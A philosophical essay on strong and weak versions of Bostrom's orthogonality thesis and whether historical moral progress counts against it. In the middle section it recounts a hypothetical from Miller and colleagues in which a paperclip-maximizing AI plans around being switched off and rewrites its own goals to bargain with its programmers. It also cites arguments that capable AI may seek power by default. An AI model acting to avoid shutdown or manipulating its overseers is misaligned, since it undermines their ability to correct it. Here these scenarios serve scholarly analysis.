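# Strong and weak versions of the orthogonality thesis, and which one moral progress threatens

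## The thesis and the challenge from moral progress

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence, whether natural or artificial, does not determine what it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual formulation. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he held that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. If he is right, we can't assume that a machine will be benevolent just because it is very capable.

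One objection to the thesis is based on history. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished chattel slavery and their most cruel punishments and gave women the vote, while also learning a great deal about the world. If learning made people better, perhaps it would do the same for other intelligent agents. Whether that inference works depends on what "intelligence", "goals" and "moral progress" mean, and people use all three terms loosely.

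### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. This excludes good judgement about what is worth wanting, which people often include in the word. Philosophical Disquisitions' blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) gives the example of someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call that person irrational, but an economist typically would not, so long as the person's preferences are consistent. In Bostrom's sense, the grass-counter may be highly intelligent, provided they are very good at getting grass counted.

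A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Almost everyone who files a tax return does so only to stay out of trouble. If the government abolished tax returns, they would no longer want to file one, but their final goals would be the same. Bostrom points out that new information changes instrumental goals all the time, but he thinks an agent normally has reason to keep its final goals. Much of the argument about moral progress depends on this distinction, though it can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent has a new final goal or only a new plan.

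The standard example of a capable agent with an alien final goal is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at metallurgy, forecasting steel prices, negotiating, and noticing that people might switch it off. It may also come to understand human morality very well, since knowing what people approve of helps in predicting them. But it uses all of this to make paperclips. It ranks its plans by the number of paperclips they yield, and no fact about human suffering changes that ranking unless the suffering affects production. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimal places of pi forever. These deliberately silly goals illustrate what the thesis allows, and one can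 accept them as illustrations without expecting anyone to build such a machine.

### Hume on belief and desire

The idea behind the example is much older than computers. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his account, reasoning only traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect won't care that one leads to the other.

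Hume's second argument is that desires cannot be contrary to reason because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world as being some way and so cannot be false. In his most famous example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not making an error of reason simply by having that preference.

Hume did allow beliefs one kind of influence over what people want. If a man longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he will stop longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't, though he will like delicious things as much as before. Hume also thought that some desires, such as benevolence, stir so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. On this view, a person who seems to have been argued into generosity may already have been generous, and may have learned from the argument only where to direct that generosity.

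If Hume is right, a mind could learn every fact, including every moral fact, without coming to want anything new for its own sake. Bostrom uses Hume's view to support his thesis but does not make the thesis depend on it.

### Four things moral progress can mean

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, motives, conduct or institutions. Philosophers neglected the idea for much of the twentieth century and have taken it up again since the 1980s, as Sauer, Blunden and colleagues recount in *Moral progress* (2021). Some philosophers count any morally desirable change as progress, but Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), reserve the full sense of the term for changes that improve people's moral capacities or result from the use of those capacities. They distinguish ten types of progress, but four broader types are more useful for a question about final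 goals.

People may simply behave better, or live under better institutions. Homicide rates in Europe fell about fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. Norbert Elias and Steven Pinker credit the fall largely to states that suppressed private violence and to markets that rewarded peaceful dealings with strangers. If they are right, people with much the same desires were, at least at first, responding to different incentives. Buchanan and Powell give an older example, the emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which extended Roman citizenship to free men throughout the empire. Some historians suspect that he wanted more taxpayers and soldiers, but the edict still made millions of people better off.

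People may also come to hold truer moral beliefs. They stop thinking that interracial marriage or lending at interest is wrong, or they start thinking that foot-binding is. Sometimes they acquire a new concept, such as sexual harassment, that lets them name a wrong its victims had struggled to describe. Conduct may not improve along with beliefs, since a man can think slavery is wicked and still own slaves. Hermann, in *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, therefore reserves "moral progress proper" for cases where both have improved.

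Wider concern is the change that philosophers discuss most, usually under Peter Singer's phrase "the expanding circle". People come to count the interests of other ethnic groups, of women or of animals, which they had ignored or discounted. This one is harder to place. Someone who has always objected to needless suffering and now learns how much a pig can suffer will start to object to some ways of treating pigs. That resembles Hume's fruit: the belief is new and the underlying concern is old. Someone else may come to care about pigs without having had any general concern of which this was an application. Historical records of laws and petitions will rarely distinguish the two. (Nor is a wider circle always a better one. Buchanan and Powell mention the case of people who give moral standing to sacred objects at the expense of beings that can be harmed.)

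Finally, people's final goals may change. A slaveholder who cared how the people he owned fared only because it affected his profit comes to want their freedom for its own sake, and will accept a loss to bring it about. The closest item on Buchanan and Powell's list is better moral motivation, which means that sympathy extends further and moral motives have more influence on what people do.

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so moral progress bears on it directly only if it involves a change in final goals. An agent can behave better because someone has changed its incentives, and it can correct its moral beliefs without changing what it wants. These improvements are relevant if they indicate or cause a change in final goals, but showing that they do requires a further argument. For moral beliefs, that argument usually relies on two views about the nature of morality.

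### Moral facts and moral motives

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) begins with two claims, that Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise and that Nyx is a black cat. Realists take both at face value, as reports of fact that are true if things are as reported. The encyclopedia's basic definition requires only this and that some moral claims really are true. Some philosophers add independence from human opinion, which is the part that matters for minds unlike ours. With that addition, if Nigel promised to drive his neighbour to hospital, he ought to go, even if he and all his friends have convinced themselves that promises do not bind.

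A moral realist can still wonder whether moral beliefs motivate anyone. Moral internalists hold that they must. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to keep a promise to a friend rather than stop to help a stranger. Ordinarily she will feel some pull towards keeping the promise, and if she changes her mind about which matters more, the pull will shift towards helping the stranger. Internalists think the pull comes with the judgement, so if she felt none at all, she did not sincerely make it.

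Externalists deny this. Two neighbours agree that giving to famine relief is a duty, but one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to give. An externalist can accept that the second neighbour really believes he has the duty but lacks the desire that would move him to act on it. Both examples adapt cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), which also makes clear that most internalism is modest. Internalists make allowances for depression and weakness of will, and contemporary philosophers do not hold that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives. So an agent might know the moral truth, feel motivated to act on it, and still do something else that it wanted more.

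Philosophers disagree about both moral realism and moral motivation. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 62 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41 per cent favoured internalism, 39 per cent favoured externalism and a quarter gave some other answer.

### The challenge

The simplest form of the challenge is that people became better as they learned more, so more intelligent agents should have better goals. Socrates held that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong, and in recent years the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has offered a similar argument. Philosophical Disquisitions presents a more careful version called the "motivating belief objection". Its strongest form combines realism, the view that there are moral facts, with internalism, the view that moral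 beliefs motivate whoever holds them. On this view, a more intelligent agent acquires more true beliefs, including some about morality, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally. Moral progress then looks like evidence that something similar has already happened to human beings.

The simple version assumes that learning caused the improvement and that the improvement changed people's final goals. It also assumes that learning more means becoming more intelligent, although a society can accumulate knowledge while its members get no better at planning. Finally, it assumes that what holds for humans, most of whom start out with some sympathy for others, also holds for agents that may start out with none.

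Many people still find the conclusion natural. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, ran nine pre-registered studies on this with 3,895 participants, mainly British. In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as either extremely high or very low, and then said how moral they expected the agent to be. They expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was an AI or a man.

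That result might only reflect how loosely people use both words. So in later studies, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition, and they split morality in two. Moral competence covered how well the agent knew moral norms, predicted good and bad outcomes and could justify its actions. Moral motivation covered how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Greater competence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a paperclip maximizer could be an expert on human norms. Greater motivation is harder to reconcile with it, and participants expected that too, though less strongly. When 362 people read about a breakthrough that sharply raised an agent's intelligence, their ratings of its moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations when the agent was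 an AI and 0.56 when it was a human. In the last study, participants expected the same kind of boost to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they were not simply reassured by its intelligence.

These experiments measure only an intuition. As Myers and Everett say, the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. The participants also judged short written descriptions, and may have applied to machines a pattern that they think they see in people. Myers and Everett doubt, however, that this explains why the effect was sometimes larger for the AI.

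It is also unclear which version of the orthogonality thesis people mean to refute when they appeal to moral progress. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, while the lesson people draw from history is about how agents tend to turn out. Someone could fully accept that lesson and still grant that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. But writers also use "orthogonality" for stronger claims about how hard it is to build an agent with a given goal and about which goals capable agents will probably have.

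## Four claims that go by the name of orthogonality

People have defended four different claims about highly intelligent AI under the name of the orthogonality thesis. The first is that such an AI could conceivably have any goal. The second adds that it would work just as well with unkind goals as with kinder ones. The third is that its intelligence is no evidence of what its goals are, and the fourth is that its goals will probably be bad. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

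### The possibility version

Bostrom's own thesis is only that, for more or less every pairing of intelligence level and final goal, an agent with both is possible. Claims of this form are easy to support and hard to refute. One clever and cruel person proves that cleverness can go with cruelty, however many clever people are kind. To refute Bostrom's thesis, a critic would have to show that no possible agent could combine high intelligence with any of a large class of goals.

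The class has to be large because Bostrom hedges. He says "more or less" twice and mentions several exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complex goal. A system may need a certain amount of processing power to have a goal at all, since a goal has to guide the system's decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

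In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, goes further and says the thesis is false if taken literally. High intelligence is hard to combine with the goal of being much less efficient, with a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or with a goal that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to handle, and holds that otherwise "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because one can always make an agent stupider. He claims only that an agent with each combination of intelligence and goal could exist, not that an agent could move freely from one combination to another.

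Lincoln Cannon argues in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) that exceptions like these defeat the thesis, because many goals are too complex for many minds and many others would undermine any agent that held them. He also noticed that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cannon is right that not every goal is compatible with every level of intelligence. But the exceptions give little support to the hope that intelligence brings goodness with it. They rule out unintelligent agents with complex goals and highly intelligent agents that want to be unintelligent, but not a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer.

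Bostrom's other hedge is "in principle". In a footnote, he explains that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings, even if we knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong likewise separates whether an agent could exist in theory from whether people could build it. For agents that people could build, he defends a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

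The words "could have" make this another claim about possibility, though it sounds like one about statistics. Armstrong contrasts it with two rival views, one that there are large categories of goals no human-designed superintelligence could have, and the other that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals. Suppose 99 of every 100 superintelligences turned out to be kind, but the remaining one could want almost anything. Both rival views would be false and Armstrong would be right, though most people would call that a very strong link between intelligence and kindness.

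Armstrong anticipates the complaint that the possibility version is too weak to be worth defending. He replies that the opposite view, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, is surprisingly common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known proponents of orthogonality, used to hold a similar view. According to a comment on Richard Ngo's essay *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Yudkowsky once thought that moral truths would motivate any AI smart enough to discover them, so he saw little need for research on giving AI systems good goals.

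### The no-added-difficulty version

Yudkowsky later divided the thesis into weak and strong forms in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article he edited with others for the online encyclopedia Arbital. The weak form is the possibility version. The strong form adds that an agent with a strange goal needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

Suppose aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce, look for plans that produced more, and still grow food and eat in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that asks the same questions because it wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the people who are paid.

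Let C_paid(g) be the least complexity and computing power that an agent needs to pursue goal g for pay at a given level of skill. Let C_want(g) be the least it needs to pursue g equally well for its own sake. The strong form says that C_want(g) is no greater than C_paid(g).

The comparison leaves out any difficulty in the goal itself. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much the aliens paid, so the strong form does not predict that any agent could do it for its own sake. A difficulty that only the unpaid agent has would refute the strong form. Perhaps any mind that thought clearly about itself would notice that paperclips are pointless and lose interest. An agent could then go on wanting them only if it had some blind spot, which might make it a worse planner than an agent working for the money.

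Like the possibility version, this is a claim that at least one suitable design exists. Yudkowsky grants that particular designs may fail the test. For instance, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that cares only about its own sensory data, would be hard to adapt to care about making huge diamonds. He also allows that someone might build an agent whose apparent goals shift as it becomes more intelligent.

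"Difficulty" here means difficulty for the agent, not for its builders. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this explicit in *Orthogonality*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They say that in principle it is "almost never that much harder" to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means. You might learn carpentry because you need a table, while your neighbour learns it because she enjoys it. But they add that we can't infer from this how easy it is to create an AI with one goal rather than another, and that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others. So someone could accept the strong form and still think nobody is likely to make a paperclip maximizer by accident.

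The AI researcher Paul Christiano has doubts about the strong form. In the comments on Arbital, he objected to the 99 per cent confidence that Yudkowsky and other readers had expressed in the thesis. Yudkowsky would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95 per cent as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed the thesis required this gap to shrink towards nothing as agents become more sophisticated. Even if a gap of 50 per cent were allowed, he thought 99 per cent confidence was much too high, though he would have called the claim "very likely".

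Christiano suggested that agents that only want to spread their own influence might have an advantage over agents that must also protect some further goal. He also thought that complex goals might take slightly more work to pursue than simple ones. If so, human values would be at a greater disadvantage than a simple goal such as making paperclips. Both arguments against orthogonality are therefore reasons for pessimism, though people sometimes assume that any such argument must support optimism.

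### The independence version

The independence version is the statistical claim that P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal), which means that learning how intelligent an agent is doesn't change the probability that it has a given goal. In a looser version, the probability stays almost the same.

This claim is about probability, so it has to specify a population, such as animals, people, or AI systems that companies train in a certain way. "All possible agents" is not much use as a population, because a list of possible agents doesn't include how likely each one is. Once the population is specified, ordinary evidence can test the claim. It is false if the more intelligent members of the population have noticeably different goals from the rest.

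Taken strictly, the independence claim conflicts with Bostrom's own caveats. If very dim agents can't have very complex goals, then knowing that an agent is very dim lets you rule out some goals. Independence does allow some goals to be more likely than others. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. If that were equally true at every level of intelligence, simple goals would be much more common than human-like ones, but knowing an agent's intelligence wouldn't help you predict which kind it had.

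Bostrom's graph puts intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes, but that does not imply that they are uncorrelated. A graph of people's heights and weights also has perpendicular axes, and taller people still tend to be heavier. Readers understandably find the independence version in the founding texts, because "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, Bostrom writes of the "independence" of intelligence and final goals, and Armstrong uses the word "independent" in his summary of the thesis. But Bostrom writes of "independence" while explaining how one might predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, one can ask what goals they meant to give it. If it began as a digital copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's goals.

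Armstrong's opening argument is harder to defend. He lists famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist, and takes their variety as a hint that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics. The list shows that highly intelligent people can have very different values, which is enough to support the possibility version. But it includes only scientists, so it can't show whether they are kinder or crueller on average than other people.

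### The default version

The default version is a forecast that P(good goals | high intelligence, no successful effort to instil them) is low. Refuting it would require showing that highly capable agents usually end up with good goals even when nobody has managed to instil them.

Bostrom comes close to saying this at the end of his paper, where he writes that a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi is no less possible than one that values human welfare, "and probably technically easier" to build. The claim about possibility follows from his thesis, but the claim that it is easier to build is a judgement about engineering and needs its own support. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two claims more clearly. They argue that gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI system bit by bit to improve its results in training, most easily produces complex, weird and unintended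 preferences. But they say that this point has nothing to do with the orthogonality thesis.

The condition about successful efforts lets an optimist accept the default version and still expect things to go well, believing that engineers will succeed in giving AI systems good goals. But "effort" has to mean a deliberate attempt. Otherwise anything that led to good goals, including an agent's own education, could count as a successful effort to instil them. The forecast would then be true by definition, because no agent could be a counterexample.

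*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from Bostrom's thesis. It takes the thesis to mean that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. If most possible goals would also give an agent reason to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing a very capable AI, that it won't seek power. One can accept this advice without thinking that bad goals are likely, because even a two per cent chance of them would be enough to rule out extreme confidence.

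### Two thousand imaginary agents

To see how the claims differ, suppose there are 1,000 less capable agents and 1,000 highly capable ones, and nobody has managed to give any of them good goals on purpose. Ten of the less capable agents have good goals anyway, and so do 100 of the highly capable ones.

Every pairing exists here, because both the highly capable agents and the less capable ones include some with decent goals and some without. Independence is false, though, because learning that an agent is highly capable nearly doubles the chance that it has decent goals, from 5.5 per cent (110 of all 2,000 agents) to 10 per cent. Among the less capable agents, the figure is 1 per cent. Still, 90 per cent of the highly capable agents lack decent goals, as the default version predicts.

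Now raise the number of highly capable agents with decent goals from 100 to 990.

| Version | 100 of the 1,000 capable agents have decent goals | 990 of the 1,000 capable agents have decent goals |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Holds | Holds |
| No added difficulty | Not settled | Not settled |
| Independence | False | False |
| Default | Holds | False |

The possibility version survives because ten brilliant agents lack decent goals. It could survive even if all 1,000 had them, since an agent can be possible without existing, although we might then suspect that something rules out brilliant agents without decent goals. The no-added-difficulty version is unsettled in both cases because the numbers don't measure difficulty. Decent goals may be common because bad goals make an agent a worse thinker, or only because the agents grew up in surroundings that encouraged decency.

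Independence can also be true while the default version is false. This would happen if 900 agents in each group had decent goals, since you could then learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Independence is about whether the proportion with decent goals changes as agents become more capable, while the default version is about how high that proportion is among the most capable. Someone who shows that learning has made people somewhat better has therefore shown something about the change, but may have shown very little about how good a highly capable agent is likely to be.

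### What people mean by "strong"

A critic who claims to have refuted "strong orthogonality" may not mean Yudkowsky's strong form. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes strong and weak theses by the environments they cover. The strong thesis says that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak thesis says that more or less any combination of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in some environment.

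They illustrate the difference with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips. As it becomes more intelligent, it realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but they would have no reason to believe it, because it would break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its goals to give the programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. A less intelligent machine would not have thought of this, so the goals the AI ends up with depend partly on its intelligence. If it had been by far the most powerful agent around, it would have had no need to bargain and could have kept its original goal. Miller and colleagues therefore present their cases as counterexamples to the strong thesis only.

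In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor starts from Yudkowsky's definitions but argues against something closer to independence. Taylor takes the strong form to mean that the program for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. But as agents learn more, they change the concepts they think in. "Paperclip" is a natural concept for a mind at about the human level, but perhaps not for one that sees the world in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor concludes that goals correlate with intelligence and that the strong form is therefore false.

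If Taylor is right about the correlation, independence is in trouble. Yudkowsky's strong form is in trouble only if an agent that wants paperclips must be worse at making them than an agent that makes them for pay. Taylor also argues that a goal takes less code if it reuses concepts that the agent already has. That would make some goals cheaper than the strong form, on Taylor's reading, predicts. But a discount on some goals isn't a surcharge on the others. (Taylor doesn't think that all minds end up wanting the same thing, either. *The Obliqueness Thesis* also rejects a "diagonality thesis", on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.)

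*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, uses the term in another sense. It accepts that a genius paperclip maximizer is possible, but disputes that an agent would keep such a goal through realistic training, competition and self-modification. Its author thinks the winners would come to value intelligence itself, though they might not be kind to us. This disagreement is about which agents are likely, so it is compatible with everything Bostrom says about which are possible.

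One version of the thesis is about how an AI is built. According to Ngo's essay, Ben Garfinkel thinks that arguments about AI risk have often relied on an extra assumption, the "process orthogonality thesis", that one can make a system intelligent and give it goals in separate steps, without either step interfering much with the other. Ngo thinks this is true of some systems. If a simple game-playing program searches through possible moves and scores the results, you can reverse the scores and get a program that is very good at losing. It is less true of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose designers built in many rules of thumb that are useful only for winning at chess. And it is doubtful for most machine learning, where the same training shapes both abilities and goals. For example, a system that trains only on a very simple task will never develop complex abilities. *Orthogonality is expensive*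 also describes a complete separation of goals from intelligence as one end of a trade-off rather than the normal case.

### Who holds the strongest claims?

The easiest claim to refute with moral progress is that learning never changes what anyone wants, since one person who came to care about something new through learning would be enough. But it is hard to find anyone who makes this claim. Hume accepts, in his example of the fruit, that learning can change some desires. Bostrom describes several reasons why an agent might deliberately change even its final goals. It might want others to trust its promises, to please someone who has preferences about its goals, or to become more compassionate. It might also discard part of a goal because storing it takes too many resources. He adds that people who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, though they don't yet,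 and may not even like children in general.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a moral argument may move a person in a way that person never thought possible. They deny only that it would move a superintelligence that cared about nothing except making tiny titanium cubes.

Critics still argue against something close to the straw man. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It equates this assumption with the orthogonality thesis, but then states the thesis as the claim that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal. It counters that evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence has values in it from the start. This may be a good reason to think that evolved creatures are unlikely to have arbitrary goals, but it doesn't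 show that no possible agent could have them.

Whether anyone holds the independence version is less clear. Some critics accuse proponents of equivocating by defending only the possibility version when challenged, which is hard to deny, and then treating bad goals as likely or even almost certain. The first premise of the boldest version of the argument is that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The second is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. The conclusion is that a superintelligence almost certainly won't have one of those goals. The first premise is the independence version, and the possibility version doesn't support it. The argument also depends on all goals being about equally likely, which doesn't follow even from independence.

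In two informal polls, effective altruists, whose movement has done a great deal to promote work on AI risk, said how they understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said it implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. But some may have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither strictly implies the other. In the other poll, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is possible in theory. An early comment there had called the statistical reading clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The polls are too small to show how common either reading is, but they suggest that the answer depends heavily on how one asks.

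Published statements that seem to express the independence version are also ambiguous. In a paper comparing work on AI safety with work on emergency food supplies, David Denkenberger and colleagues cite Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". That could mean that any goal is possible or that all goals are equally likely. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill describes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI would "almost certainly" have different aims from humanity. This is a forecast, which he presents as the scenario people associate with Bostrom's book. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, argues for the default version when he asks why we should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason to think we are aiming at it. None of them explicitly says that the probability of a goal is the same at every level of intelligence.

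Miles's question raises the real issue of whether we can learn anything about probable agents from a claim about possible ones. In a long exchange about this in the comments on Ngo's essay, one commenter imagines that you are about to roll a strange many-sided die. At first you think only one symbol means disaster, but then you learn that every symbol except one does. The commenter argues that you should now be much more worried, even if you know the die is loaded. Ngo replies with an example he credits to Garfinkel. Almost all the possible ways of putting together a car would leave out the steering wheel, but we can learn very little about real cars from that, because their builders are trying to make something they can drive.

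Both examples are persuasive because we know much more about one than the other. If we have no idea how the die is loaded, counting its sides is a reasonable place to start. We know a lot about how people make cars, which makes the count almost irrelevant. So the number of bad goals an agent could have matters less as we learn more about how agents get their goals. Human history is one place to look for that knowledge, if we can work out what made people's goals change.

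## What drove moral progress

Moral progress bears on orthogonality only if intelligence, or something that tends to grow with it, helped cause that progress. If Britain had given up slavery only because sugar stopped being profitable, we would learn very little from abolition about what goals a highly capable machine will have. The causes therefore matter more than how far things have improved, though the record of improvement is more mixed than the word "progress" suggests.

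### The record

Slavery was normal for most of recorded history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown mentions Greece and Rome, Viking raids, and a trade across the Sahara that lasted into the twentieth century. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's estimate that about 95 per cent of the world's people once worked as slaves, serfs, debt bondsmen or convicts, or under some other compulsion. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. According to Anderson's *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the nineteenth century.

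Women's legal position changed later but just as completely in many places. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and most other countries followed over the next seventy years. Courts also became less cruel. Some ancient societies punished a man who raped another man's daughter by having his own daughter raped, and European courts long used torture to get confessions. Cesare Beccaria attacked such practices in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), and most governments have since outlawed torture, though some police forces still use it.

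The atrocities of the twentieth century count against this. Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world when its government murdered about six million Jews, and the governments of Stalin and Mao caused the deaths of millions of their own citizens. All three governments relied on modern administration. Intelligence, in the sense of skill at finding means to ends, made these crimes easier to commit.

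Factory farming is another product of that skill. It kills tens of billions of animals a year, most of which spend their lives in close confinement. Brown remarks that people in the future may assume we didn't understand what we were doing, but he finds the ethical objections to eating meat convincing and still eats a lot of it.

Countries' values have, on the whole, become less alike since 1981. If learning pushed everyone towards the same values, we might expect the opposite as countries grew richer and better educated. The World Values Survey polled 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, covering each country at least twice. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions about values that were included in every round. The spread between national averages grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important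 quality in a child. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people choosing obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Countries can also diverge while moving in the same direction. Hong Kong and Canada both doubled their income per head between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half although both places had become more tolerant. Across Asia and Africa as a whole, however, attitudes on the most divisive questions hardly moved. Neighbouring countries did become more alike, which is what one would expect if people pick up values from those around them. (Forty years is a short time, and questions about divorce and obedience leave out matters such as slavery, on which most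 countries had already come to agree.)

### Progress or drift?

If moral opinion had drifted without direction for three hundred years, people at the end would still judge earlier generations by their own standards. They would find the most recent generations the most enlightened and call the change progress.

Sauer replies that we also judge old science by present science, and don't conclude that scientific progress is an illusion. This is weaker than it looks, because a chemist can point to explosives that go off whatever anyone believes. His other reply is better. If a nation of chess players woke up as poker players, their new contempt for chess would be arbitrary. But suppose some players had found the old rules unbearable, demanded changes, tried a few and kept the ones that suited more people, and neighbouring countries had then copied them. That would be a kind of learning, and it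 would have started from people's dissatisfaction with the old rules.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by how it came about as well as by its result. If people changed a norm because they had corrected a bias, or because they had tried another way of living and found that it worked, we have some reason to think the new norm is better. This test doesn't require us to assume that our present values are correct.

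Buchanan and Powell take an example of such a bias from Tocqueville. An aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution begins a letter to her daughter like any loving grandmother. She then mentions that after a protest against taxes in the village, the authorities broke its leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, which she says sets a fine example. If her rank had made her unable to feel that these neighbours could suffer, then people who deal with villagers as equals are better placed to judge what happened to them.

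This is the best reply to the objection, and it fits abolition well, since slaveholders also judged people who had no chance to answer them. It helps less with factory farming, because pigs will never join the discussion on equal terms. A society could take great care to hear everyone and still be wrong about pigs. It also takes a prior moral view to say that ignoring the villagers was a bias but ignoring the wishes of dead ancestors is not.

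This dispute doesn't affect the independence version of orthogonality, though. That version would be false of people if their final goals had shifted predictably as they became more intelligent, even if the shift wasn't an improvement.

### Reasoning that widens concern

The most direct route from intelligence to better goals is argument. According to Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) starts from the idea that morality requires disinterested justification. If I have to defend my conduct to the rest of my tribe, I have to give reasons they could accept, not just say that it is good for me. Once I reason like that, it is hard to justify considering only my tribe. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which people may step onto without knowing how far up it goes.

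Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and the gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning. Steven Pinker suggests that there was also a "moral Flynn effect", because people who were used to thinking abstractly found it easier to step outside their own point of view. Of the proposed causes, this comes closest to a simple link between intelligence and goals. But the rise in scores came too late to explain the abolition of the slave trade or Beccaria's campaign, and it was already under way during some of the twentieth century's worst massacres.

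There is also a gap in the argument itself. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, whose work Sauer discusses, tell the story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis. A mother in a village sheltered him after she realized that there was no essential difference between him and her own son Marius. That is a good thing to realize, but logic didn't require it. There is no contradiction in thinking that it would be wrong to hand my son over to the Nazis and fine to hand over yours. Someone has to supply the premise that the difference between them doesn't matter. (Michael Huemer, who makes this point, believes that people can see the truth of such premises by intuition.)

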